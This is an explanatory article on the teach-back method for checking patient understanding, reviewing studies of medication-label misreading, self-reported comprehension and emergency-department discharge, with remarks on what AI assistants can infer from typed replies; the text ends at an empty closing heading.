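# Checking That Users Have Understood: Teach-Back Evidence and AI Assistants

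## Why people's own report of understanding is not enough

Teach-back is a health care method for checking that a patient has understood advice. The clinician asks the patient to restate the advice in their own words, corrects what is wrong or missing, and asks again until the restatement is right. According to *Teach-back*, a systematic review by Talevski, Wong Shee and colleagues (2020), the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association both recommend the method, although clinicians use it unevenly.

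People now take many of the same questions to AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT or Claude that answer typed questions in ordinary language. These programs use a large language model, which is software that learns to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. An assistant can tell a user how to space the doses of an antibiotic, or which symptoms after a blow to the head require a hospital visit. Even correct advice can do harm if the user misunderstands it. Research on patients and laboratory studies of how people judge their own knowledge suggest that the obvious check, asking "Does that make sense?", is a poor guide to whether the user has understood.

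### Hearing, recall, comprehension and application

Suppose a doctor treats a woman for a skin infection and sends her home with a week's supply of antibiotic capsules. She should take one capsule three times a day, and come back if the redness spreads or she develops a fever.

A patient may never hear some of the advice she needs, perhaps because the doctor leaves it out. Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information*, listened to discharge conversations in an emergency department in Delft, the Netherlands. The doctors mentioned the symptoms that should prompt a return visit in only 63 per cent of these conversations, though nurses sometimes covered them separately while putting on a cast. A patient may also hear the advice but not recall it. Talevski and colleagues cite studies in which patients accurately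 recalled less than half of what they heard about medication and diet.

The woman may remember "three times a day" word for word without understanding that she should space the doses across the day, or that spreading redness is a sign that the drug is not controlling the infection. She may also understand all of that but be unable to apply it to circumstances the doctor did not describe. If she gets up at half past nine and eats lunch at noon, she may not know whether to take the second capsule with lunch. If she is shivering on Saturday night and has no thermometer, she may not know whether she has a fever. A relative raised the first problem in the focus groups of *Handling polypharmacy*, a study of older people on several medicines, describing a late riser and wondering whether the lunchtime tablets came too soon after the morning ones.

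Terry Davis, Michael Wolf and colleagues showed in 2006 that people can be much better at stating an instruction than at carrying it out. *Patients Commonly Misunderstand Medication Instructions* (Lin, 2007) summarises the design. The researchers recruited 395 English-speaking patients from the waiting rooms of three American primary care clinics in poor communities, showed each of them five labelled medicine bottles, and asked how they would take each medicine. Three physicians who knew nothing about the patients marked the answers, which had to give the dose, timing and duration to count as correct. They marked 374 of the 1,975 answers wrong, about 19 per cent. Patients who had correctly stated the instructions for one of the medicines, a cough remedy, then had to count out a day's pills.

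HealthDay's *Prescription Labels Often Misunderstood by Patients* reports that 70.7 per cent of patients with low literacy correctly stated the instruction to take two tablets twice daily, but only 34.7 per cent could show how many pills that made in a day. The usual mistake was to take two pills a day instead of four. In Northwestern University's *Study Finds Many Patients Don’t Understand Their Prescription Medicine Labels* (2006), Wolf blamed the awkward wording, not the patients' arithmetic. According to the same release, having patients merely repeat instructions to a clinician may not prevent errors. Asking for the patient's own words, as teach-back properly done does, may not be enough either. The interviewers in this study asked "How would you take this medicine?", which is close to what a clinician using teach-back might say, and many patients gave an acceptable answer without a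 working grasp of the dose.

Understanding depends a good deal on wording. Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*, reviewed 28 studies of medicine labels, including further results from the 2006 interviews. Ninety per cent of those patients correctly interpreted a label that told them to take one tablet in the morning and one at 5 p.m., compared with 73 per cent for a label that said to take one teaspoonful three times daily. An adviser who says when to take each dose therefore prevents much of the misunderstanding before any check begins, although one patient in ten still got the clearer label wrong.

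Parents do no better with their children's medicine. In another study in the same review, 326 parents and other carers read the instruction to give one dropperful twice daily. When they had to measure the dose and say when the next one was due, 77 per cent made a dosing error.

### Health literacy

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use information to make health decisions. The tests for it are often much narrower than this definition. In the 2006 label study, for example, people read 66 medical terms aloud and were scored on their pronunciation. Maghroudi and colleagues cite estimates that 14 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Europeans have limited health literacy, with the European figures ranging from 29 per cent in the Netherlands to 62 per cent in Bulgaria. Because the tests differ so much, the gap between the American and European figures probably means little.

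People with limited literacy misunderstand more, but people with adequate literacy also make mistakes. In the label study, 62.7 per cent of patients with limited literacy got at least one of the five labels wrong, as did 51.3 per cent of those with marginal literacy and 37.7 per cent of those with adequate literacy. About a fifth of those with adequate literacy could not give the right number of cough tablets for a day. The patients came from clinics for the poor, and wealthier patients might have done better. Some instructions, though, are hard for nearly everyone. When Davis and colleagues showed warning labels to 251 patients at a hospital clinic, 84 per cent correctly interpreted "Take with food", but only 7.6 per cent correctly interpreted a label warning against taking dairy products, antacids or iron preparations within an hour of the medicine.

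Mahajan and colleagues note that earlier studies also found comprehension deficits (an incomplete or wrong grasp of at least one part of the advice) in 41 to 78 per cent of patients going home from emergency departments, and that many of those studies did not select patients by education or income. Fluent writing is weak evidence that someone has understood a dosing schedule, so an adviser who checks only the people who seem to read or write poorly will miss a large share of the misunderstandings.

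### Why people say yes

Some people who say they understand know that they do not. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports two online surveys that asked a total of 4,510 American adults whether they had ever avoided telling a health care provider various things. In the younger sample, 31.8 per cent had hidden that they did not understand the provider's instructions, as had 24.3 per cent of the second sample, who were aged 50 and over.

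People's reasons for hiding confusion are harder to determine, because the published figures pool seven kinds of concealment, from bad diets to borrowed prescriptions. Across all seven, people cited embarrassment in 61 per cent of cases in the younger sample and 50 per cent in the older one. The next most common reasons that plausibly bear on confusion were not wanting to seem a difficult patient (51 and 38 per cent), not wanting to take up more of the provider's time (45 and 36) and not wanting to look stupid (38 and 31). The most common reason overall, fear of judgement or a lecture, was not an option for people who had hidden their confusion, so those figures don't apply to them. The samples were also volunteers from online panels, and "ever" could mean once in a lifetime. The surveys do establish that this kind of concealment is ordinary behaviour.

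A kinder question might get people to admit confusion they are hiding, but it would not help with those who do not know that they have missed anything, and they appear to be the larger problem. The best evidence comes from *Patient Comprehension of Emergency Department Care and Instructions* (Engel, Heisler and colleagues, 2009), which reports interviews with 140 English-speaking adults, either patients or their main carers, after discharge from emergency departments in two American health systems. Each person rated their own understanding of four things: the diagnosis and its cause, the care received in the department, the care needed afterwards, and the instructions about when to return. Two of the researchers then independently compared what each person recalled with the medical chart, on a five-step scale from no agreement to complete agreement.

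Seventy-eight per cent of patients fell short of complete agreement in at least one of the four areas, and 51 per cent in two or more. Care after discharge accounted for 34 per cent of the deficits, and diagnosis and cause for only 15 per cent, so patients were weakest on a part of the advice that they would have to carry out alone. When their comprehension was deficient, they perceived any difficulty only 20 per cent of the time. If that figure is taken at face value, a clinician who relied on these patients to report their own confusion would have missed four in five deficits.

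There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Anything less than complete agreement counted as a deficit, which is a strict standard. The interviews tested recall, so they could not show whether people would have acted correctly. More seriously, the chart may record advice that nobody gave, and patients can hardly notice that they are missing advice they never heard. The Delft researchers avoided this problem by listening to the conversations and asking only about what the doctor had said. About half of their patients still had a deficit after an ordinary discharge, which supports the high rate of misunderstanding. The figure of 20 per cent for awareness comes from Engel and colleagues' 140 people and may not hold in other settings. The general finding that most people with a deficit do not notice it seems much more reliable than the exact proportion.

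The adviser's impression of whether someone has understood is no better. Talevski and colleagues cite one study in which 77 per cent of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57 per cent of the patients could recall it correctly.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described a related error, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure. After learning to use a seven-point scale, participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated their understanding again.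 Their ratings were lower after they had tried to explain than before.

How much of this is a real illusion is open to dispute. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, suspected that people first rate how well they know what a zipper does, and only later discover that the question was about how it works. They tested 83 undergraduates and told some of them at the start to rate their knowledge of the physical workings. In that group, the illusion disappeared for a hand-operated air pump and shrank for the zipper. This is a good criticism of the original experiment, but it doesn't make "Do you understand?" a reliable check, because that question is at least as vague as the original rating scale. A patient who answers yes may sincerely mean that she has the gist.

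For advice, a more important limit is that the illusion depends on the kind of knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil found it strongest for mechanisms, weaker for facts and stories, and small or absent for procedures such as cooking pasta. "One capsule three times a day" is a procedure, though an unfamiliar one, so the illusion mainly affects the explanatory part of advice, such as why to finish the course or why spreading redness is dangerous. For the instructions themselves, the label and emergency-department studies are better evidence.

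Trying to explain something lowers people's confidence, but it may not show them where they went wrong. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) ran three preregistered experiments with 240 to 327 participants each. People who tried to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, afterwards reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. This looks like a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. If so, a patient who struggles to restate the advice she was given may become less sure of herself without realizing that she has the dose wrong, so someone else has to compare her restatement with the advice.

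### What an AI assistant can see

An explanation, whether good or bad, can make people's own reports less reliable by leaving them feeling that they have understood. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) cites research in which explanations that presented common misconceptions as correct science left learners with a strong sense of understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that language models are especially prone to produce this feeling because they arrange a problem into a neat chain of reasons, choose examples close to the user's life and write with confidence. It argues that users then see less need to check elsewhere. The paper does not measure these effects, but it cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues that points the same way. After seeing explanations of how an AI system behaved, users felt that they understood it but did poorly when they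 had to predict its decisions in new cases.

Ratings of understanding still appeal to developers because they are easy to collect. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), researchers added a language model's explanations to charts showing how other AI systems reach their outputs, and readers' perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale. Such a gain is welcome if comprehension also rises, but Chromik's result is a reason to measure comprehension separately.

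An assistant also has less to go on than a nurse does. A nurse can see a patient hesitate, watch her use a measuring spoon, and perhaps phone two days later. An AI assistant usually has only the words the user types. Some assistants accept speech and pictures, and some keep notes from earlier conversations, but they rarely learn what the user did afterwards. A user who will take four tablets a day and one who will take two can both type "Got it, thanks". Some of the reasons for staying silent in Levy and colleagues' surveys, such as not wanting to waste a clinician's time, may well matter less when people talk to an AI assistant, though the surveys did not cover that. Greater candour would in any case help only users who already know they are confused.

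## How a teach-back is carried out

The name "teach-back" is older than the medical practice. *Training-of-trainers*, a paper about a laboratory management course, credits a "teachback" method to Gordon Pask in 1975. In American health care guidance, the method dates from about 2003. The American Medical Association mentioned it that year in a manual for clinicians, according to Krames' *The teach-back method*. The National Quality Forum, a standards body, named it a top safety practice in a document from the same year, which Coleman (2026), a family physician, cites in the talk *We ask, "Does that make sense?" and patients say, "Yes"*. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) included it as Tool 5 in the 2010 edition of its *Health Literacy Universal Precautions Toolkit*, and still publishes an updated version.

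### The steps

The clinician first decides what the patient has to get right. AHRQ's training module recommends two to four key points per visit, with the most important first. Coleman's draft policy for hospital discharge lists the patient's main problem, what to do about it, and why doing it matters. UnityPoint's *Teach-back Observation Tool*, a form for scoring clinicians at work, has a more practical list, which covers symptoms to call the doctor about, key medicines, critical self-care and follow-up appointments. Coleman's list doesn't explicitly include warning signs, which may matter more than the name of the problem for someone going home with an infection.

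She then explains the points in plain language, checking the patient's understanding of each small portion before starting the next. In Tool 5, AHRQ calls this "chunk and check" and advises against leaving all the checking until the end of the visit. Plain language takes some care, because patients often do not know the medical meaning of ordinary-looking words, including Coleman's examples "fasting", "fracture", "benign" and "negative".

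Clinicians may explain things better when they expect to check the patient's understanding. Darren DeWalt, a physician who co-wrote the AHRQ toolkit, says in *The ABCs of health literacy* (O'Reilly, 2012) that teach-back "changes how we communicate the information that first time around", because clinicians who hold themselves accountable for understanding explain better. This is one expert's experience, not a measurement, but it is plausible. If DeWalt is right, some of the benefit of teach-back comes before the patient says anything, and the difference between trained and untrained clinicians in a trial will partly reflect better explanations, not just the check.

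When asking for a restatement, the clinician should make it clear that she is checking her own explanation. AHRQ suggests opening with something like "I want to make sure I explained things clearly" and then asking, for instance, what the patient will tell a partner about the visit. Howard Zeitz, an allergist whom O'Reilly interviewed, uses a version of this question. The patient has an ordinary reason to explain the plan in full, since the partner was not in the room. Another of AHRQ's sample questions, which asks for the three most important things to know about diabetes, seems weaker because a patient could answer it well from general knowledge and still not know what to do at home.

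The clinician compares the patient's answer with the points chosen beforehand. AHRQ does not regard teach-back as a memory test, so patients may look at a handout while they answer, but they should not read it aloud. The standard in Coleman's draft policy is an "acceptably safe" understanding of key information. Under this sensible standard, a patient passes if she would take her antibiotic correctly, even if she forgets its name.

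If something is wrong or missing, the clinician explains it again and asks again. AHRQ's module tells clinicians to rephrase the explanation rather than repeat it, whereas an article from the American Academy of Family Physicians tells them to "repeat the recommendation". Repetition may be enough for a patient who did not hear the explanation, but if the patient misunderstood it, hearing the same words again mostly makes them easier to recite.

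The cycle ends when the patient's restatement is right. Some patients will not manage this, and AHRQ's module suggests that after several attempts the clinician bring in a relative or friend, ask a colleague to explain, or take a break and try again later. *The effect of a pharmacy-led transitional care program on medication-related problems post-discharge* describes a hospital programme with a firmer limit. Staff clarified and re-checked at most twice more, then alerted the patient's community pharmacy, which could check again during a home visit. A limit of this kind seems about right for most patients. O'Reilly reports a study of 144 people, with an average of 6.5 prescriptions each, who needed 2.6 tries on average to explain correctly how and when to take their medicines.

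### A worked example

Before the woman with the skin infection goes home, a nurse sits down with her and the box of capsules. "This is an antibiotic," the nurse says. "It kills the germs in your skin. Take one capsule three times a day, spread across the day, for seven days." The nurse then checks the woman's understanding: "That was several instructions at once, and I want to be sure I was clear. When you get home, how will you explain to your husband when you're taking these?"

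The woman says she will take three a day for a week. She gets up at half past nine, so she will have one then, one with lunch at noon and one with dinner at seven.

The number of capsules and the length of the course are right, but the first two doses are only two and a half hours apart, and more than fourteen hours separate dinner from the next morning's capsule. "Three a day for a week is right," the nurse says. "I didn't explain the spacing well. Each capsule wears off after some hours, so you don't want two close together and then nothing all night. Instead of meals, think of getting up, the middle of the afternoon and bedtime. What times would those be for you tomorrow?" The woman works out that they would be half past nine, about half past four and half past eleven.

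The nurse has left the warning signs until now. She draws a line around the red patch and explains that if the redness crosses it, or if the woman feels feverish or starts to shiver, the drug may not be working and she should come back the same day. The nurse then asks the woman what would bring her back before the week is up. The woman mentions the line, fever and shivering, and the nurse stops there.

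A nurse who listened only for "three times a day" would have accepted the first answer. The woman revealed her mistake by describing her own day. The second question also made her work out new times, which she could not do by repeating the nurse's words.

A restatement can be useful even when it is correct. In an example from AHRQ's module, a mother correctly explains that her daughter needs amoxicillin at every meal for ten days, then mentions that the school does not like to give medicine. The clinician changes the prescription to two doses a day. In the module's other version of the visit, the clinician asks only "Do you have any questions?", the mother says no, and the problem with the lunchtime dose never comes up.

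### Common faults

Many clinicians think they are checking understanding when they ask a question that patients can answer with "yes". AHRQ states that "Do you understand?" and "Does that make sense?" are not teach-back questions. Coleman writes that nods, murmurs of "mm-hmm" and silence after "Do you have any questions?" also mislead clinicians.

Parroting is harder to spot because the answer is correct. A patient who says "one capsule three times a day, spread across the day" was listening, but may only be repeating the instructions. A clinician who suspects this can ask a question the instructions don't answer, such as what time the patient will take the second capsule.

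Other clinicians use the check to quiz patients on details that don't affect what they do, such as the drug's chemical name. This wastes one of the few questions a tired patient will tolerate, and it may revive the fear of looking stupid that led her to hide her confusion.

Clinicians can also easily stop too early. The patient gets something wrong, the clinician corrects it, the patient says "Oh, right", and both move on. But "Oh, right" is no better as evidence than the "yes" that teach-back was meant to replace. To find out whether the correction worked, the clinician has to ask the patient to teach it back again.

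### Show-back

Words are a poor test of a physical skill, so in show-back, which AHRQ calls the "show-me" method, the patient demonstrates the skill while the clinician watches. She might count out pills, fill a syringe or use an inhaler. O'Reilly tells of a man whose doctor had prescribed a nasal spray for a blocked tube between the nose and the ear. When he complained that it was not working, the doctor asked him to demonstrate, and he sprayed it into his ear. Nobody had told him where to spray it, so he could have restated every instruction he received without revealing the mistake.

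Clinicians can repeat a show-back in rounds, as they do with a spoken restatement. In their review, Talevski and colleagues describe a study of 42 hospital patients with asthma or chronic lung disease, and report that 86 per cent used an inhaler correctly after one round of teaching and demonstration, and all did after a second. The study was small and had no comparison group, and patients who use an inhaler correctly in front of a teacher may not do so a month later.

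### Teach-to-goal

In teach-to-goal, the teacher chooses a standard in advance, usually correct answers to a set list of questions, and repeats the teaching and testing until the person meets it. Researchers often use it when they ask people to consent to a study. They record each attempt, so their reports show how many rounds people need.

Rebecca Sudore and colleagues described one such process in *Use of a modified informed consent process among vulnerable patients* (2006). They recruited 204 people aged 50 and over, 40 per cent of whom had limited literacy, for a trial of forms on which patients record their wishes for future care. Staff read a simple consent form aloud and then asked seven questions. If a person missed any, staff reread the relevant passages and asked the missed questions again. The share of people who had answered everything correctly was 28 per cent after the first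 pass, 80 per cent after the second and 98 per cent by the end. According to UCSF's *Low literacy increases risk of death and misunderstanding of medical consent forms* (2006), a university press release, staff had stopped frequently during the reading to ask whether people understood. Most people still missed at least one question the first time, which suggests that asking them whether they understood had not caught all their misunderstandings.

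Some of the people who recovered quickly on the second pass may have understood no more than before. The press release describes the questions as true-or-false, so someone who hears the same question again can guess that the first answer was wrong and switch to the other one.

Two other consent studies also found that fewer than half of people got everything right at first. Ahalt, Sudore and colleagues (2017), in *“Teach-to-Goal” to Better Assess Informed Consent Comprehension among Incarcerated Clinical Research Participants*, asked 129 older people in jail nine questions about a study. Forty-six per cent passed on the first attempt, 44 per cent on the second and 7 per cent on the third. The researchers excluded the remaining four people (3 per cent), who never passed. In *Clinical Research in Low-Literacy Populations*, people had to teach back eight points instead of answering set questions,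 and about 40 per cent managed all eight at the first attempt. The studies differ too much for a close comparison, but they all suggest that an adviser should plan for at least one correction.

Excluding people who fail makes sense in research, where the rule protects them from joining a study they do not understand. *The advance care planning PREPARE study among older Veterans* has a similar rule, with a limit of three attempts. A hospital cannot refuse to discharge a patient because she failed a teach-back about her antibiotics, so in ordinary care a failed check has to lead to other help. Coleman's draft policy requires staff to record a follow-up plan in these cases.

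### Disputes over the definition

Shersher, Haines and colleagues (2021), in *Definitions and use of the teach-back method in healthcare consultations with patients*, reviewed 66 publications and found that definitions of teach-back were inconsistent and left some steps implied. They recommended that a definition include an explicit statement by the clinician that she is checking her own communication. Seely, Higgs and Nigh (2022), in *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, adopted this idea, requiring a "framing statement" before the first check, partly to spare the patient stigma.

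The framing statement is polite and may well produce franker answers, but it seems an odd part of the definition. A clinician who leaves it out can still find and repair a misunderstanding, whereas including it doesn't help if the clinician then ignores a wrong answer. *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) gives a better definition, which centers on the cycle of restating, re-explaining and re-checking.

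Studies that use the same cycle can differ greatly in how much teaching surrounds it. In one of the trials that Talevski and colleagues reviewed, women with breast cancer attended eight to eleven sessions of an hour and a half or more. In others, emergency nurses used teach-back while giving discharge instructions. Both count as teach-back in the literature, but a result from the first kind of study is weak evidence of what a single question at the end of a conversation would achieve.

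### How often clinicians do it

Fidelity, or how closely clinicians carry out the check as designed, is a problem even among those who believe in it. *Perception Versus Reality* (Feinberg, Ogrodnick and colleagues, 2019) studied 16 residents (doctors in specialist training) at two clinics near Atlanta. They rated teach-back's importance at 8.3 out of 10, and the paper reports that they believed they used it 60 per cent of the time. But audio recordings of 80 visits contained two instances, or 2.5 per cent. The residents then attended a one-hour session with videos, sample phrases and a discussion of the first recordings. In 78 visits over the next three months, they used teach-back 41 times, or 53 per cent.

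The 60 per cent figure is less reliable than the others. It comes from a survey item that let residents answer "never", "some", "many" or "all" patient visits, and it appears to be the share who chose "many", not an estimate of how many visits included a check. The gap between belief and practice is still very large. The study had no untrained group to compare the improvement against. A recorder was in the room both before and after the training, so being observed cannot by itself explain the change, but after it the residents also knew what the researchers were listening for. Six of the 16 residents never used teach-back even after training.

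Training also changed how the residents worded their requests. In the two early instances they sounded like examiners, asking questions such as "Can you tell me again what I just told you?" After training, they more often began by acknowledging that they had covered a lot.

The recordings, though, mostly measured whether residents asked. The scoring guide accepted "Can you repeat what I told you about your medicine?", which encourages parroting. After the training, all but two patients who were asked gave a satisfactory answer, and those two said only "I'm good" and "Everything is good", so the residents had no wrong answers to correct. That success rate is hard to reconcile with the consent studies, or with the Delft emergency department, where about half of patients left with a gap in their understanding. It seems more likely that some errors were missed, because patients were asked for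 a broad summary of the plan and marked leniently, than that the advice in these clinics was simpler.

Trials of teach-back often don't make clear what clinicians did. In *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, a 2026 review by Şenol and colleagues, only five studies clearly described how they had prepared the people who delivered it. Şenol and colleagues recommend that future trials define the core components of teach-back and measure how closely clinicians follow them. UnityPoint's observation form would be a reasonable start, since the observer records whether the clinician asked for a teach-back, explained again and re-checked.

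## What teach-back does for understanding and memory

Researchers usually test teach-back by having staff use it with one group of patients and advise another group in the usual way, then asking both groups what they remember. Patients questioned right after a teach-back remember more, sometimes much more. But the advantage shrinks within days, and in two studies that gave both groups the same teaching, it was either short-lived or too small to detect.

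### The Delft emergency department

Mahajan and colleagues give the fullest figures, from a Delft study of 483 adults going home with a new medical problem. The first 239 patients, seen from June to November 2018, had an ordinary discharge. The researchers then spent a week introducing the nurses to teach-back with presentations, letters and pocket cards. The next 244 patients, seen from November 2018 to January 2019, had an ordinary discharge followed by a teach-back. After the doctor left, a nurse who had been in the room asked them to restate the diagnosis, the treatment, the follow-up appointments and the symptoms they should return for. The nurse then explained again, in different words, whatever they could not restate.

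A researcher who had also listened to the doctor then asked each patient four questions, one on each topic, and scored the answers from 1 (no comprehension) to 4 (complete comprehension). Researchers asked the same questions by telephone two to four days later. The table gives the percentage of patients whose comprehension was incomplete.

| Topic | Ordinary discharge, same day | Teach-back, same day | Ordinary discharge, 2–4 days later | Teach-back, 2–4 days later |
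|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one topic | 49.0 | 11.9 | 53.1 | 34.1 |
| Diagnosis | 18.8 | 2.5 | 19.1 | 8.3 |
| Treatment | 21.8 | 4.1 | 25.8 | 9.2 |
| Follow-up appointments | 13.4 | 3.8 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| When to return | 41.3 | 8.1 | 51.4 | 30.1 |

Teach-back took 1 minute 39 seconds on average, on top of a discharge conversation of 3 minutes 11 seconds. With teach-back, the share of patients who left with a comprehension deficit fell by three quarters.

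About half of the difference between the groups had disappeared by the time of the phone call. Deficits had changed little in the ordinary group but had nearly tripled in the teach-back group. At least 45 of the 217 teach-back patients who answered the phone had shown complete comprehension at discharge and then lost some of it. The biggest loss was in knowing when to return. Three in ten of the patients who had heard the warning signs from a doctor and then reviewed them with a nurse could not list them all a few days later, when a patient with a skin infection might well need them.

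The effect looks smaller in the average scores at discharge, which were 3.72 out of 4 in the ordinary group and 3.95 in the teach-back group, a difference of about 6 per cent. The two sets of figures are consistent, because most patients understood most topics and a single partial answer counted as a deficit. Which figure matters more depends on the advice, since a patient who understands three topics but misses the warning signs has a good average and may still come to harm.

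Teach-back also could not make up for advice the doctor never gave. The researchers skipped the question on warning signs for the 37 per cent of patients whose doctor had not mentioned any, so these patients could not be counted as having a deficit on that topic. The published percentages imply that 13 patients in the teach-back group had heard the warning signs but still could not give them in full after the check. Another 83 had heard nothing about warning signs from their doctor. Some of the 83 probably heard them from a nurse putting on a cast, but omission still looks like a bigger problem than misunderstanding once teach-back was in use.

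Restating alone cannot expose a gap of this kind. A patient who was told nothing about warning signs, and mentions none, has described the conversation accurately. The nurse will notice the omission only if she compares the answer with what the patient ought to know, perhaps using a list of warning signs for each common injury. Similarly, an AI assistant that checked a user's restatement only against its own earlier answer could find points the user had missed, but would not detect anything missing from the answer itself.

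### How far to trust the Delft result

Because the researchers did not randomize patients, something besides teach-back could have changed between the two periods. The groups differed somewhat in education, and 68 per cent of the ordinary discharges took place in the department's busy hours, between 2 and 7 p.m., compared with 44 per cent of those with teach-back. Rushed doctors may explain things badly, but busy hours had no significant effect on the scores when the researchers adjusted for several such differences. Differences of this size seem unlikely to explain a fall from 49 to 12 per cent.

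Doctors in the second period may also have explained things more carefully because they knew a nurse was about to check. Mahajan and colleagues argue that being observed should not have affected the difference between the groups, because researchers watched both, but the nurse was an extra observer for only the second group. Doctors mentioned warning signs to about 66 per cent of patients in the second period and 60 per cent in the first, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

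The way the researchers measured comprehension is a bigger concern. The scorers knew which patients had received a teach-back, and telling a partial answer from a complete one takes some judgement. The test also covered the same four topics as the nurse's questions. Patients in the teach-back group had gone through the answers minutes earlier and heard their mistakes corrected, whereas the others were answering for the first time.

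Letting one group rehearse the test questions weakens the comparison less here than it would in a school experiment, because the four topics are what patients need to know at home, and being able to state them has some value. But the result at discharge partly reflects very recent rehearsal, so the telephone figures are a better guide to what patients remembered.

Those later figures have weaknesses too. The researchers could not reach 19 per cent of the ordinary group, compared with 11 per cent of the teach-back group. Recalling something also makes it easier to recall again, and by the time of the phone call, the ordinary group had recalled the advice once, with the researcher, and the teach-back group twice. Some of the remaining advantage may therefore come from this practice rather than from the correction of mistakes. The practice is still a benefit of teach-back, but a short quiz might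 provide it too.

### Other emergency departments

Griffey and colleagues (2015) avoided the problem of consecutive groups by randomly assigning 408 patients with limited health literacy at an American emergency department to discharge with or without teach-back. They tested the patients immediately afterwards. Talevski and colleagues, who rated the trial's quality as strong, report that the teach-back group better understood their medicines, self-care and follow-up needs. The differences in the other areas tested were not significant. The p-values for the three gains ranged from below 0.03 to below 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. The p-values do not measure how many more patients understood, which a hospital would want to know when deciding whether teach-back is worth the time.

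Slater and colleagues (2017) compared 105 emergency patients who had a teach-back with 104 who did not, again in separate periods. They waited 6 to 30 hours before testing, so their study tests memory better than Griffey's. The teach-back group recalled 82.1 per cent of the discharge information and the other group 70.0 per cent. Talevski and colleagues rated this study's quality as weak.

The studies disagree on which parts of the advice teach-back helps with most. Mahajan and colleagues report that Slater's patients improved most on their diagnosis and not significantly on their medicines, nearly the reverse of Griffey's finding. Talevski and colleagues list medicines among Slater's improvements, so part of the contrast with Griffey may come from how the reviewers read Slater's paper. In the Delft study, patients improved on all four topics at discharge. These three studies are not a sound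 basis for concluding that teach-back works for one kind of information and not another.

In all three studies, patients could state more of the advice they had been given soon after a teach-back. This finding is fairly secure because one of the studies was randomized and the three took place in different hospitals with different kinds of patients.

Slater's patients could also look at written instructions while they answered. Those in Delft had none, since Dutch emergency departments do not usually provide them. This may help explain why the loss over a few days was so visible in Delft. A written record can remind a patient of advice she has forgotten, but if she read "three times a day" as "with meals" the first time, she will probably read it that way again. An AI assistant's advice is usually text that the user can reopen, so forgetting may matter less than it did in Delft, but early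 misunderstanding may matter just as much.

### Before an operation

The effect was much smaller when the US Veterans Health Administration tried a computer-prompted version of the method on people about to have surgery. *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) reports a randomized trial with 575 patients at seven of the agency's medical centres. Clinicians used a computer program called iMedConsent to take all of them through informed consent, in which patients learn about a procedure's risks, benefits and alternatives before agreeing to it. For one of the two groups, the program included an extra module in which patients recounted what they had heard.

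Patients then answered a questionnaire about their own procedure. Those who had used repeat back scored 71.4 per cent on average, and the others 68.2 per cent (p = 0.03). On a test of twenty questions, the difference would be about two thirds of one correct answer. According to the software's time stamps, clinicians spent 2.6 minutes longer on consent when they used the module.

The gain was largest among patients awaiting surgery to clear a narrowed artery in the neck, who scored 73.4 per cent with repeat back and 67.7 per cent without. This is weak evidence that repeat back works better for that operation than for others. When researchers divide a trial by type of surgery, some group will show the largest gain even if the true effect is the same for all of them.

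The three-point gain in comprehension took 2.6 minutes, while in Delft deficits fell by 37 percentage points in less time. Much of that contrast comes from the scoring. On a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 1 to 4, the Delft average would have risen from about 91 to about 98. The comparison is then about eight points against three, which is still a considerable difference but a much smaller one.

The rest of the gap has several plausible causes. A questionnaire about an operation probably covers details that patients did not have to restate, so they could not do well by repeating a rehearsed answer. The comparison group already had a structured computer-based explanation, which may be better than what a busy emergency doctor says. According to the trial's abstract, patients recounted what they had been told, but there is no mention of clinicians correcting them and asking again. If many clinicians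 stopped after the first answer, the trial tested only part of teach-back.

Clinicians and patients knew which version they were using, but the trial was large, randomized and run in several hospitals. Its result therefore deserves more weight than the size of the effect might suggest, particularly for predicting how well a check built into software would work, since the prompt would appear automatically but there might be no one to follow up on a wrong answer.

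### Informed consent and interactive tools

A broader review of informed consent found 52 studies, published between 2008 and 2018, of 60 interventions meant to improve patients' comprehension. It counted how many of the interventions did significantly better than the usual consent process.

| Type of intervention | Significant improvement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Written material | 6 of 14 | 43% |
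| Video, pictures or models | 15 of 27 | 56% |
| Several types combined | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Interactive digital tools | 11 of 13 | 85% |
| Discussion with testing and feedback, or teach-back | 3 of 3 | 100% |

The reviewers concluded that interactive methods appeared to work better, especially when they included teach-back or testing with feedback. The figures support interaction over passive reading and watching, but they can't show whether teach-back works better than digital tools. If teach-back succeeded in 85 per cent of trials, the same rate as the digital tools, it would still succeed in all of three trials about 61 per cent of the time.

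The result for digital tools is encouraging for designers of AI assistants. Patients seem to benefit from software that lets them explore an explanation, and several kinds of interaction might work without patients restating it aloud. But the "interactive digital tools" ranged from clickable lessons to apps, and none of these studies tested a conversation with a modern language model. Nearly half of the 52 studies had a high risk of bias, and only four examined whether results differed by health literacy.

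In one trial in the review, a clearer explanation improved comprehension without anyone asking patients to restate it. The trial divided 100 patients awaiting cataract surgery into four groups. Those who had only the usual conversation with a trainee doctor averaged 7.7 out of 12 on a test. Patients who also received an information sheet written at an American second-grade reading level (about age seven) averaged 10.8, which was about 26 percentage points higher. Those who instead received an eighth-grade sheet averaged 9.1, which was not significantly better than conversation alone. The groups were small and the risk of bias was high, so the exact scores may not be reliable.

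### The same teaching with and without the check

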